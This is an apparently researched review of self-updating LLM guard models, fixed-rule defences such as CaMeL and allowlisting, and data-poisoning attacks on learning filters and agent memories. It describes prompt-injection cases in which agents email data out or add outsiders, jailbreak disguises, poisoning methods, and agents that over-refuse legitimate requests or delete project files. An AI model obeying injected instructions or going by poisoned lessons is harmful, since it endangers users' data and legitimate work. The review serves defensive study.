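SESG addresses both gaps, partly by keeping people involved. It starts a round of learning in response to either a new jailbreak technique or a harmful topic that the guard has never learned about. A new jailbreak technique puts a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form. Sangfor's security team collects these techniques from customer feedback, its own attack exercises, recent papers and security forums. The new topics are expressed in ordinary language, and customers report most of them. A bank, for instance, might notice that the guard is letting through requests for help with gambling.

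SESG also searches live traffic for harmful topics that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar conversations in the training data, and averages the distances to them:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The cosine is close to 1 when two conversations mean nearly the same thing, so a high score indicates an unfamiliar subject. SESG keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile for its training data. Even if all the traffic resembled that data, about 1% would exceed this threshold, or 10,000 in a million. The system therefore groups these conversations by meaning and reports only groups of at least 30. A member of the security team decides whether a group is a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise.

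For each confirmed threat, the team supplies at least 30 examples and a description of the boundary between harmful and harmless use. In the gambling case, coaching someone to bet is harmful, while analysing gambling to prevent fraud is not. This takes about two hours and is the last human step unless the round fails.

### From 30 examples to a new model

Three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the system derives rewriting rules from the security team's examples and applies them to stored requests that are already labeled. One technique in the study disguises requests in classical Chinese, so the rules introduce archaic grammar and replace explicit words with literary allusions. The rewriting preserves each request's intent, so its label still holds. Harmless requests are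 rewritten in the same way so that the guard learns not to treat classical Chinese itself as an attack.

For a new harmful topic, the models imitate the examples and write harmless counterparts on the same subject. For example, one harmful text about a gas leak tells readers to switch on the exhaust fan, which can ignite the gas, while its counterpart tells them to open the windows and leave. The two texts have the same subject and tone, so the guard has to learn to distinguish them by their advice.

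A validation step checks the format of every example and compares its label with the boundary the security team drew. It also checks the batch as a whole. For instance, examples of a new technique must cover all ten categories of harm on Sangfor's list. Anything that fails goes back for repair.

SESG then adjusts the batch to the deployed model's errors. The model classifies each example eight times, and SESG treats an example as hard if the model is wrong at least once or its average confidence is 80% or lower. SESG keeps every hard example and adds fewer easy ones, with proportionally more from the side the model already handles well.

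The easy examples prevent overcorrection. In the gambling round, the deployed model was missing most harmful requests, so the hard examples were mostly harmful. When Ming and colleagues trained on hard examples alone, the new model wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless test items, compared with 1.5% for the mixture. Training on all 4,000 examples worked nearly as well as the mixture in the gambling round and equally well in another. The mixture's main advantage over the full set is its smaller size, which saves time in every later round.

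Each round trains a fresh copy of the base model on the examples kept from all rounds so far. If a round goes badly, the operator can discard the result, and none of it carries over to the next version.

### The release rule

SESG decides whether to release a model by its F1. If TP is the number of harmful items the guard catches, FP the number of harmless items it wrongly flags and FN the number of harmful items it misses, then

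F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Ming and colleagues' gambling test has 357 harmful and 399 harmless items. The original guard's published rates correspond to 152 harmful items caught, 205 missed and 71 false alarms. Its F1 was therefore 304/580, or 52.4 on the paper's scale, which multiplies F1 by 100. After the gambling round, the guard caught 353 harmful items, missed 4 and raised 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 98.6.

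To meet the thresholds, a model must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one compared with the previous version. Models that come close get a corrective round of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. Two of the six published rounds needed this correction, which raised the score for classical Chinese from 92.65 to 96.65 and for role-play attacks from 93.46 to 98.44.

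The rule sets no separate limit on false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a guard that caught every attack could wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones and still score above 95. Sangfor's harmless test items are deliberately hard, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic should be lower, but Ming and colleagues do not publish that figure.

The rule does not cover general safety benchmarks either. Scores on six of them stayed broadly stable, though one dropped from 77.75 to 73.76 in the gambling round and then recovered most of the loss. The 5-point limit applies to each version separately, so small losses could add up. They did not in the published rounds, and the score for classical Chinese never fell below 95 after its own round.

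### SESG in use at Sangfor

The scores below cover six of the 15 threats. The AdaptiveGuard column comes from Ming and colleagues' own comparison.

| Threat | Original guard | SESG after the threat's round | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 93.59 |
| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 98.98 | 18.80 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 70.05 |
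| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 86.35 |
| Role-play attacks | 84.13 | 98.44 | 94.49 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 57.95 | 97.00 | 92.52 |

AdaptiveGuard never started learning about false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, because its detector didn't flag the wording as unusual. On the other four threats, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. The researchers gave it the full batches anyway, and it still scored lower than SESG on all six threats. A rival team ran this test, and AdaptiveGuard did slightly better on a public set of role-play attacks. But its failure to start learning about the first two threats follows from its design, since it learns only from inputs that look unusual.

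The largest improvement, from 21.56 to 98.98, was in a category that includes a question about hot pot based on the false premise that Chongqing belongs to South Korea. Sangfor's categories of harm follow the content rules of the country where it operates, and a guard built elsewhere may have no reason to block such a question. The result shows that SESG can teach a model a new policy quickly, but not that it can keep up with a clever attacker.

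Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on three sets of published attacks that it had not trained on, and it scored between 92.36 and 97.08. These sets contain no harmless items, so false alarms cannot lower the score. The lowest score, 92.36, means that the guard caught about 86% of the attacks in that set. The learning carries over to attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic, but a noticeable share still gets through. Repeating the process with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters gave similar improvements.

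A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective stage. SESG failed to deal with one of the 15 threats, an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, and the security team took over after two failed attempts. SESG also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it can't yet catch an attack that builds up over a long conversation.

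People still confirm every trigger. Ming and colleagues believe this makes the system hard to poison, which is plausible, since an attacker would have to mislead a person about a whole set of examples. But the researchers did not test this in the main experiments or the appendices, either by trying to slip bad examples past the security team or by running the system without the confirmation step. The team's approval also covers only the original evidence, not the thousands of examples that language models write from it.

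### Guards that learn from published attacks

SESG learns mostly from what goes wrong in its own traffic. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries to anticipate attacks by learning from published research. Its guard monitors AI agents that use a computer, which can cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. For example, an agent might read a settings file while fixing a bug and later send its contents to an outsider.

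BraveGuard's search agent starts from a few terms, such as "memory poisoning", and adds new ones as it reads. It collected 110 papers and sorted what it found into 32 attack methods and 28 categories of risk. A language model turned these into 7,308 tasks. The OpenClaw agent carries out such tasks, and the system labels each complete run as safe or unsafe. The guard trains on the labelled runs, and its mistakes on a separate set of runs determine what the system searches for and generates next.

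Feng and colleagues measured what each part contributed by training one guard model in stages and testing it on AgentHazard, a benchmark that several of them had helped build. The untrained guard had an F1 of 2.02. Training on runs from a fixed, hand-written list of risks raised it to 62.18. Two automatic forms of learning then raised it further: adding risks from recent research brought it to 78.94, and learning from the guard's own mistakes brought it to 89.22.

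Guard models trained with BraveGuard averaged 82.38% accuracy on this benchmark, compared with 38.79% for existing guard models. But the average for existing models includes several made for checking chat messages. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, reached 74.14%.

The improvement also came with many false alarms. The guard's published scores in the staged test imply that the benchmark had 195 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones. Before training, the guard caught 2 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 1 safe one. Afterwards it caught 178 and wrongly flagged 26, or 38% of the safe runs. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged even more, which suggests that these safe runs are hard to judge, and the rate could be much lower for everyday work. But a guard with a rate near 38% could not block actions automatically without stopping much legitimate work.

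BraveGuard cannot learn about attacks that nobody has published. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a way to generate new attacks by pairing a guard with an automated attacker. The attacker keeps a growing collection of jailbreak strategies and uses the results of earlier attempts to choose what to try after a failure. In each round, the guard trains on the attacks the attacker produced against its current version.

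Defender, a commercial classifier from StackOne, learns from published attacks. It looks for hostile instructions in the material an AI agent receives from its tools. *Closing the Loop* (Dingeto, 2026) describes how an agent searches research papers, code repositories and public datasets every week for new attacks. The system tries each attack on several leading models and on Defender. It adds an attack to the training data if the attack works on a leading model and Defender misses it. It also adds harmless text that Defender wrongly flags. In one week of June 2026, the system found 54 new samples, 31 of which Defender had missed.

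Most of StackOne's runs add examples to the training data without human review. An operator decides whether to retrain the classifier and release the result, and a new version cannot be released if it raises more false alarms on a fixed set of harmless material. Dingeto argues that these checks would also stop planted examples, but the company has not published a test of this or any overall measure of performance.

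### What these systems are free to change

| | AdaptiveGuard | Rapid Response | BraveGuard | StackOne's Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | A small set of added weights | The guard model's weights | The guard model's weights | The classifier's weights |
| Which evidence counts | Any prompt that looks unusual enough | Observed jailbreaks and imitations of them | Published research and agent runs based on it | Published attacks that Defender misses, and its false alarms |
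| How large a change | No stated limit | Refusal rate held near its earlier level | No stated limit | No increase in false alarms on a fixed test |
| Who or what approves | A distance threshold | No approval step in the experiment | No approval step described | An operator |
| How to undo it | Remove the added weights | Restore an earlier copy | Restore an earlier copy | Restore the previous release |

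Retraining can alter a guard's response to almost any input, so these systems can change far more than LiSA, which can only add notes. They have less control over the rest of the update loop. SESG generates its own training data and selects between further training and release, but it cannot set what counts as a threat. Ming and colleagues also mention a "release review" at Sangfor without explaining it, so a person may also have input at the end.

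AdaptiveGuard comes closest to open-ended learning because it selects its own lessons and updates itself immediately. It has done so only in simulations where every lesson was correct. Sangfor and StackOne both sell products built on self-updating guards, and both keep people involved. Sangfor's staff approve the evidence before the system trains on it, while StackOne usually lets the system gather evidence and has an operator approve the new model.

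## The case for fixed rules that do not learn from traffic

Supporters of fixed rules reject learning from traffic because attackers write some of it. They also doubt that a filter should try to recognise attacks at all, since nobody can list every attack that someone might invent. They think security should rest instead on a list that an organisation can write, covering the programs it uses and the actions it wants an AI agent to take.

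The programmer Simon Willison applies this reasoning to AI agents. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he writes that "99% is a failing grade" for a detector, because attackers will search for the 1% that gets through. He compares the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. He argues that attackers would have broken into websites almost at once if the sites had relied on a defence that failed 1% of the time.

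### Default deny on ordinary computers

Antivirus software blocks the programs it recognises as bad and allows the rest, whereas a computer under default deny runs only the programs on an approved list, or allowlist. This stops new malware from running, because nobody has approved it. The US standards agency NIST publishes the main official guidance on introducing the method, *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015).

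An administrator first decides how the computer will recognise an approved program. A file name is a poor choice, since an attacker can give malware the name of a common program. A cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents, is much stronger because any change to the file produces a different hash. But every software update also changes the hash, and someone must add the new value to the list. A rule that trusts a publisher's digital signature still works after updates, but it also allows old versions with known flaws. Sedgewick and colleagues consider using signatures and hashes together the most accurate choice, though it takes a lot of work to maintain.

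The administrator then builds the list, either from vendors' data on known good files or by scanning a fresh installation that no one has used. The administrator tests the list in audit mode, in which the computer logs unlisted programs but still lets them run, and adds any legitimate programs the list has missed. The administrator then turns on enforcement, which should be rolled out in stages, and the computer blocks unlisted programs or asks someone to decide.

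Default deny works best on computers that do the same work every day, such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend it for high-risk machines, but they consider it generally infeasible for home and small-office computers that nobody manages centrally. In 2015 they thought the same of many phones. ThreatLocker, which sells default-deny software, has since extended its product to mobile devices, according to CRN's *ThreatLocker CEO On How Zero Trust Expansion Makes It ‘Much Harder’*.

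ThreatLocker argued publicly for default deny in 2026. In CRN's *ThreatLocker CEO*, chief executive Danny Jenkins calls the idea of fighting AI with AI "complete garbage". He says AI can observe what a program does but not why, and that backup software and data-theft software behave exactly the same way. His colleague Rob Allen told an industry audience that AI had sorted websites with 85% accuracy in the company's tests, but that for deciding which software may run, "15 percent wrong is catastrophic" (Alspach, 2026, *AI Can ‘Self-Create Attacks’ But Security Controls Aren’t Keeping Up*).

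Allen's figure is weak evidence about malware, because sorting websites is a different task. Jenkins's point about intent is stronger, but default deny cannot detect intent either. It relies on someone judging the backup program legitimate beforehand. Alspach also describes an intruder who downloaded dozens of files within four minutes, while the victim's security vendor sent its alert after 20 minutes. An allowlist already in force has no such delay, but it would have helped here only if the intruder had needed to run unlisted software.

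### Fixed plans for AI agents

An AI agent has to read text from strangers to be useful. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, counters this by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads any text from strangers.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, a planner and a reader, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program. The reader extracts facts from untrusted text but cannot use any tools. If a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a meeting reminder, the program fetches the email, has the reader extract the address and sends the reminder. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files,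 the agent does not delete them, because the program has no deletion step and the planner never receives the email.

An attacker could still trick the reader into returning a false address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from. Since the address came from an email, the interpreter marks it as untrusted. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a written policy, which might allow mail only to known addresses and otherwise require the user's approval. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that users asked for approval too often may start agreeing to everything.

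The protection also depends on accurate records, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in them. Suppose a program sets a variable to 0 and changes it to 1 only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value now depends on the email.

### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, chat and travel, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. In *KAIROS* (2026), Hempel, Loose and colleagues ran CaMeL on it with GPT-4.1. Attack success fell from 47.0% to 0.2%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 82.7% to 38.0%. In the *SecureClaw* paper (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own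 systems.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who include one of CaMeL's creators, found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the penalty for fixing the plan in advance depends heavily on the model. They divided the AgentDojo tasks among several cooperating agents and also used AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so the table shows only the penalty for fixing the plan.

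| Harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo tasks, no defence | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, no defence | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.0% |

Fable 5's AgentDojo figures leave out the many tasks it refused. Each figure in the table is uncertain by roughly 6 to 11 points either way. Stronger models generally lost less, but Fable 5 still lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench.

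Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result calls for one, but CaMeL can only follow the steps already in its program. In some runs, one agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, which CaMeL used anyway because its plan was fixed.

The benefit varies too. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so CaMeL lowered its score on the AgentDojo tasks by 13 points without preventing any successful attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that such a model is safe, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model in a large-scale test.

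### Successors to CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent, and its protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator did not act on the instruction, but it included the retrieved text in its request to a messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it messaged Julie and sent the email.

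Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL. The extra restriction lowered GPT-5.5's score on the AgentDojo tasks by another 7 points.

Another successor checks the whole plan before any step runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert the planner's program into a map of the paths it could take, then test the map against rules about the order of steps. One rule covers an agent that can cut a computer off from the network. If the computer's name came from untrusted text, the plan must satisfy

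A[¬isolate U confirm]

Here A means "on every path" and U means "until", so no path may isolate the computer before confirming it. If a path breaks the rule, the system describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

### Keeping the list current

Critics point out that an allowlist also has to change. Organisations adopt new programs and vendors publish patches, and an outdated list may block both. To save work, some products offer a learning mode, which records what runs on a computer for a period and approves it. If an intruder's program is already running, the list will include it. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that this danger arises whenever an administrator builds a list from a computer that isn't clean.

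Supporters reply that an organisation can instead build its list from a fresh installation. For computers already in use, Sedgewick and colleagues advise scanning for malware first, then removing anything found or rebuilding the machine. But a scanner can miss malware it doesn't recognise, so this advice depends on the kind of detection that default deny was supposed to replace.

To handle patches, many products let an administrator name trusted updaters, such as the organisation's patch-management software. The allowlist then accepts any file that a trusted updater adds or changes. This keeps the list current without learning from general traffic, but an attacker who takes over a trusted updater can get any program approved.

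### Misusing what the list permits

An attacker may not need an unlisted program. The React2Shell flaw, for example, was in web servers that their owners had good reason to approve. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, most allowlisting products check files in storage but do not protect approved programs from tampering in memory. Jenkins's example also weakens his argument, because an intruder could use an approved backup program to copy data out.

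Fixed plans have a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so its program must allow for many situations and averages about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. One common branch deals with cookie notices. When the researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Extra checks, including some by other models, did not reliably prevent this.

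The restriction also reduced the number of tasks completed. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it, the protected version completed 31 on a single attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts.

Foerster and colleagues reply that an attacker can still only choose among actions already in the plan. Diverting a bank transfer would take several coordinated deceptions, whereas a fake cookie notice needs only one. CaMeL's data policies could limit the damage further, but they are hard to apply here because a click at a given point on the screen can mean almost anything.

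### Where no clean list exists

A company that wants new customers must accept email from strangers, so it cannot list every legitimate sender in advance. Legitimate requests to a chatbot are even harder to list. Sangfor's guard, for example, had to distinguish betting advice from fraud analysis, but the two use much the same vocabulary, so no list of permitted words would separate them.

Supporters of fixed rules have a partial answer, which is to let any message in but limit what it can cause, as CaMeL does for agents. This approach fails when the text itself does the harm, as with a scam email that fools a person or a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon. Hempel and colleagues explicitly do not try to solve the problem of harm caused by an agent's written answers.

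### Concessions on each side

KAIROS, a system built by Hempel and colleagues, shows that fixed rules may need to rely partly on a model's judgement. It checks an agent's actions against a written policy that states which sources to trust, which data is sensitive and where that data may go. When the system refused everything the policy could not settle, GPT-4.1 completed 42.7% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. When a second language model judged those actions, completion rose to 85.1%, with no measurable loss of security. Attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time. On another benchmark, where the attacker tuned its instructions against KAIROS, 8.8% succeeded. The judging model does not learn from traffic, but it has to recognise bad actions, which supporters of fixed rules had hoped to avoid.

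The case for fixed rules still leaves some room for bounded updates, because few organisations can maintain a long allowlist entirely by hand. A trusted updater resembles a bounded update, since it limits both the source of the evidence and what may change. Fixed rules are a poor substitute for filters that learn when the problem is spam or harmful requests. Jenkins himself accepts that AI can help security teams investigate unusual activity faster.

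Supporters of learning also rely on fixed rules where mistakes would do the most harm. For example, user corrections cannot turn off Armorer Guard's password alarms. Peng and colleagues likewise recommend Rapid Response only where a single failure does little damage.

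## What an attacker can teach a filter that learns from traffic

Supporters of fixed rules object that attackers write some of the traffic a learning filter learns from. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have tested how serious this problem is by writing misleading traffic and measuring what filters learn from it.

Attackers have different aims. A spammer wants a particular kind of message to get through. A company bidding for a contract might want the filter to block a rival's legitimate bid. Someone else might want the filter to make so many mistakes that its owner turns it off.

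An attacker can pursue any of these aims by getting false labels into the training data, for example by reporting harmless mail as spam. Careful labelling prevents that. But the attacker can also send real attacks containing material that causes the filter to learn a false pattern, even though the operator labels the attacks correctly.

### Spam full of ordinary words

SpamBayes, a free spam filter that builds on Graham's word counts, had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. It sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues considered an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail. Their attacker can write the text of messages but cannot influence the labels, so every attack message enters the training data correctly labelled as spam.

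An attacker can make SpamBayes misclassify legitimate mail by sending spam filled with words that people use in ordinary correspondence. After the filter trains on such a message, it treats each of those words as slightly stronger evidence of spam, so legitimate mail that contains them gets a worse score. In one experiment, researchers added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Each attack message contained 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

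The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages. A cap on message length would force an attacker to send many more messages to have the same effect.

A targeted attack needs far fewer words. The attacker guesses words that a particular future message will contain, such as the names of a rival bidder and its products, and puts them into spam. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified 32%. These percentages are rough because the researchers used only 20 target messages.

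They also tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, leaves out any training message that makes the filter worse. For each new message, it draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from mail with known labels. It trains the filter with and without the new message, compares the mistakes on the 50 test messages, and averages the result over five draws. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two caught every attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary ones.

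This defence failed against the targeted attack, which harms a future message and so may do no visible damage to stored mail. The test was also unusually sensitive because the training sets were small, so a message that had a large effect when added to 20 others would have little effect among 10,000.

Word attacks raise the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so the other defence let the filter reset its cut-offs to match the new scores. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mailbox, it marked almost all spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort the spam by hand again.

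### Real worms with irrelevant features

The worm detector Polygraph builds its simplest signatures from the byte strings that all its samples share, so a worm's author can mislead it by planting shared strings in the samples. Newsome, Karp and Song carried out this attack on Polygraph, their own system, in *Paragraph* (2006).

Suppose a worm's author chooses α irrelevant features and includes each one in any given copy with probability *p*. The chance that a particular feature appears in all of the first *s* samples is pˢ, so Polygraph's signature will contain about αpˢ irrelevant features. It catches a new copy only if the copy has every one of them. The expected share of copies that it misses is therefore

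miss rate = 1 − p^(αp^s)

Suppose an attacker has α = 400 irrelevant features and includes each one in a copy of the attack with probability p = 0.995. After 100 samples, the signature still requires about 242 of them. A new copy contains all 242 about 30% of the time, so the filter misses about 70% of copies. After 500 samples, about 33 irrelevant features remain and the miss rate is 15%. Without this interference, three samples were enough. Tests with a real attack on a web server matched the formula, and the 400 features fit into padding that the attack needed anyway.

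Newsome and colleagues also modelled an outbreak among one million vulnerable machines. They assumed that the learner monitored 1,000 addresses, labelled every sample correctly and distributed each new signature instantly. A worm that varied everything it could, but carried no misleading features, infected 4,990 machines before an accurate signature stopped it. With 400 irrelevant features and p = 0.999, it infected 305,000.

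Accurate labels do not help because a label marks a whole sample as an attack without identifying which part does the damage. A perfect labeller would give Polygraph the same samples with the same labels. More samples do help, but the worm keeps spreading while Polygraph collects them.

The choice of learner matters. Hamsa, another signature generator of the time, stops adding to a signature once it raises few enough false alarms, so it includes fewer irrelevant strings. Under the same conditions, Hamsa missed 5% of copies after 100 samples.

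Polygraph can also score features instead of requiring all of them, and irrelevant features that never occur in harmless traffic do not weaken this version. But an attacker can give the worm features found in a small portion of harmless traffic. That traffic may then score higher than the worm, so no threshold separates the two. The operator has to block the harmless traffic or miss every copy of the worm, however many samples the system collects. Newsome and colleagues suggest that spammers could similarly add phrases from job offers to their messages. A filter that learned to block those phrases could then stop a real offer.

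False labels can mislead Polygraph too. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues had each copy of a worm also send a decoy that looked suspicious but attacked nothing. Polygraph's designers had reported that it worked even when 80% of its suspicious samples were not worms, but it could no longer reliably produce useful signatures when 50% were decoys. Ordinary noise has no pattern, but each decoy shared strings with the worm copy that sent it, so Polygraph tended to group the two together and miss what the worm copies had in common.

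Newsome and colleagues point out that monitoring a server can show whether a sample really breaks in, which would filter out the decoys. They recommend similar monitoring to guard against irrelevant features, because it can also show which bytes caused the break-in. But this requires running the vulnerable software under close observation, which slows it down considerably.

### When the defence does the damage

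An allergy attack causes a learning filter to generate a signature that matches normal traffic, so the filter blocks a service it should protect. The term comes from Chung and Mok's *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, published in the conference volume *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (2006).

Chung and Mok tested the attack on Autograph, one of the early generators that Polygraph improved on. Autograph collects traffic from machines that seem to be scanning a network and turns the most common pieces into signatures. The researchers made two machines act like scanners and send fragments of the web request they wanted Autograph to block. They tried this with requests for three pages on their university's website. Whenever the fragments were long enough for Autograph to use, at least eight of ten rounds produced a blocking signature.

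Autograph has a list of strings it must never use as signatures, and the researchers had filled it with pieces of these same requests. The attack still worked because fragments cut at different points did not match the list. Many of the resulting signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer. The researchers replayed recorded traffic, so they did not measure how other suspicious activity on a live network would affect the attack.

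A backtest should catch such a signature, but Chung and Mok point out that an attacker can target traffic that does not exist yet. Many web addresses follow a predictable pattern, such as the date on a news site or the number of a security bulletin. A signature for next month's bulletin matches nothing in today's traffic, so it would pass the backtest and then block readers the day the bulletin comes out. Chung and Mok did not test this version, but it relies on the same weakness as the targeted spam that got past Reject On Negative Impact.

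Chung and Mok trace the problem to generators that ignore how the matched bytes contribute to an attack. They consider Vigilante, a system from 2005, safe by design. It replays an attack in an isolated environment, records how the input takes control of the program, and blocks only input that would have the same effect. It would therefore not block a harmless web request, however often an attacker repeated it.

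### Poisoned firewalls and guard models

*WAPP* (2026) reports a similar failure in a web firewall that learns from live traffic what people normally enter in each field of a form, and blocks everything else. On one login field, a policy learned from clean traffic blocked all ten test attacks. Poisoning 1% of the training data made the policy unsafe, and poisoning 10% made it no worse. A defence that screens the training traffic kept the policy safe at every poisoning level tested, but its false positive rate exceeded the study's 5% limit.

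This result also matters for fixed rules, because it shows that a little hostile traffic may be enough to corrupt an allowlist built in learning mode.

An attacker can teach a guard model to block legitimate requests. *Rapid Poison* tested an attack on Rapid Response, a method that retrains a guard on imitations of newly observed jailbreaks. At a poisoning level of 1%, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 flagged nearly all harmless exam questions written in the attacker's chosen format. The attack had little effect on other formats, so a release test with few questions in the chosen format could easily miss the damage.

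An attacker may be able to mislead a filter using only true examples. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which writes a security policy whenever it classifies an agent's action as harmful. They hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel in material that an agent was reading on Slack. The agent did so, and SED correctly classified the action as harmful. But the policy it wrote could treat membership changes as unsafe in general, even those the user had requested.

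Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, five in each of ten runs. After a single attack, it completed 18 (36%). In a second batch of ten runs, it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In both batches, every poisoned run had at least one legitimate request refused. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. SED still blocked all 60 attempts at the original type of attack, so it would have scored perfectly on a security test that counted only blocked attacks.

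The damage also lasted as the agent went on with ordinary work. The agent's success rate recovered to between 60% and 65%, but the policy stayed in memory.

Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of corrupting SED more directly, and all failed. For example, fake audit logs and receipts did not fool its judge in any of ten attempts. *Membrane* (2026) likewise found that poisoning increased false refusals more than missed attacks. But the attack on SED works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Three other models, including Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, ignored it, so SED had nothing to learn from.

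Two fixes helped. One gives the model that writes the policy a legitimate request resembling the attack, so that the model has to state how the two differ. The other tests each new policy before SED saves it. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and if the policy would refuse them or doesn't take into account who asked, SED can try up to twice to narrow it. In the batch with a 52% success rate, the first fix raised the rate to 82% and the second to 88%. With a different agent model, the first fix did better than the second, at 72% against 60%. The agent still refused some legitimate requests even when the policy was correctly worded, because it applied the policy too cautiously.

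### Poisoned memories

Many AI agents keep a memory of earlier work, which takes in untrusted material and affects later decisions much as a learning filter does. *HEAMS* (2026) tested a memory system called MilaMem with 360 attacks that planted false or malicious content. Without protection, the planted content influenced 60% of the agent's answers. When a language model screened each memory before storage and again before use, that share fell to 11.39%, or 41 attacks.

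*SAFE-Mem* (2026) stores an untrusted claim as a record of what the source said and gives it no authority to direct the agent. With GPT-5.6-terra, the system stored the planted content in 38.0% of cases, but the content reached the agent at the critical moment in only 1.1%, compared with 30.2% without a defence. Attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, and 6.2% with the older GPT-4o-mini. Authority depends on where a claim came from, so the system does not have to recognise hostile text. Attackers who forged the owner's signature or disguised instructions as background information could not raise the authority of their claims.

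A lesson's source alone is a poor guide to whether the lesson can be trusted when an agent drew it from its own work. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an unverified note equates routine cleanup with emptying an entire workspace, and the agent turns the note into a general lesson. When a user later asks it to delete temporary files and keep the project files, the agent follows the lesson and deletes both.

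ExpGuard learns which lessons are dangerous by running the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the original lesson and once with a neutral version whose instructions have no force. If an attack succeeds only with the original, the lesson counts as an attack risk. If the agent completes the task only with the neutral version, the lesson counts as a risk to ordinary work. A model trained on these paired runs estimates both risks from the lesson's text, its origin, the current task, and the files and actions connected to them.

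Live use does not require paired runs. When the agent looks up a lesson, the model estimates the risks before the agent sees it. If the larger risk is too high, a language model rewrites the lesson and ExpGuard checks it again. ExpGuard withholds a lesson that still looks dangerous after a set number of attempts.

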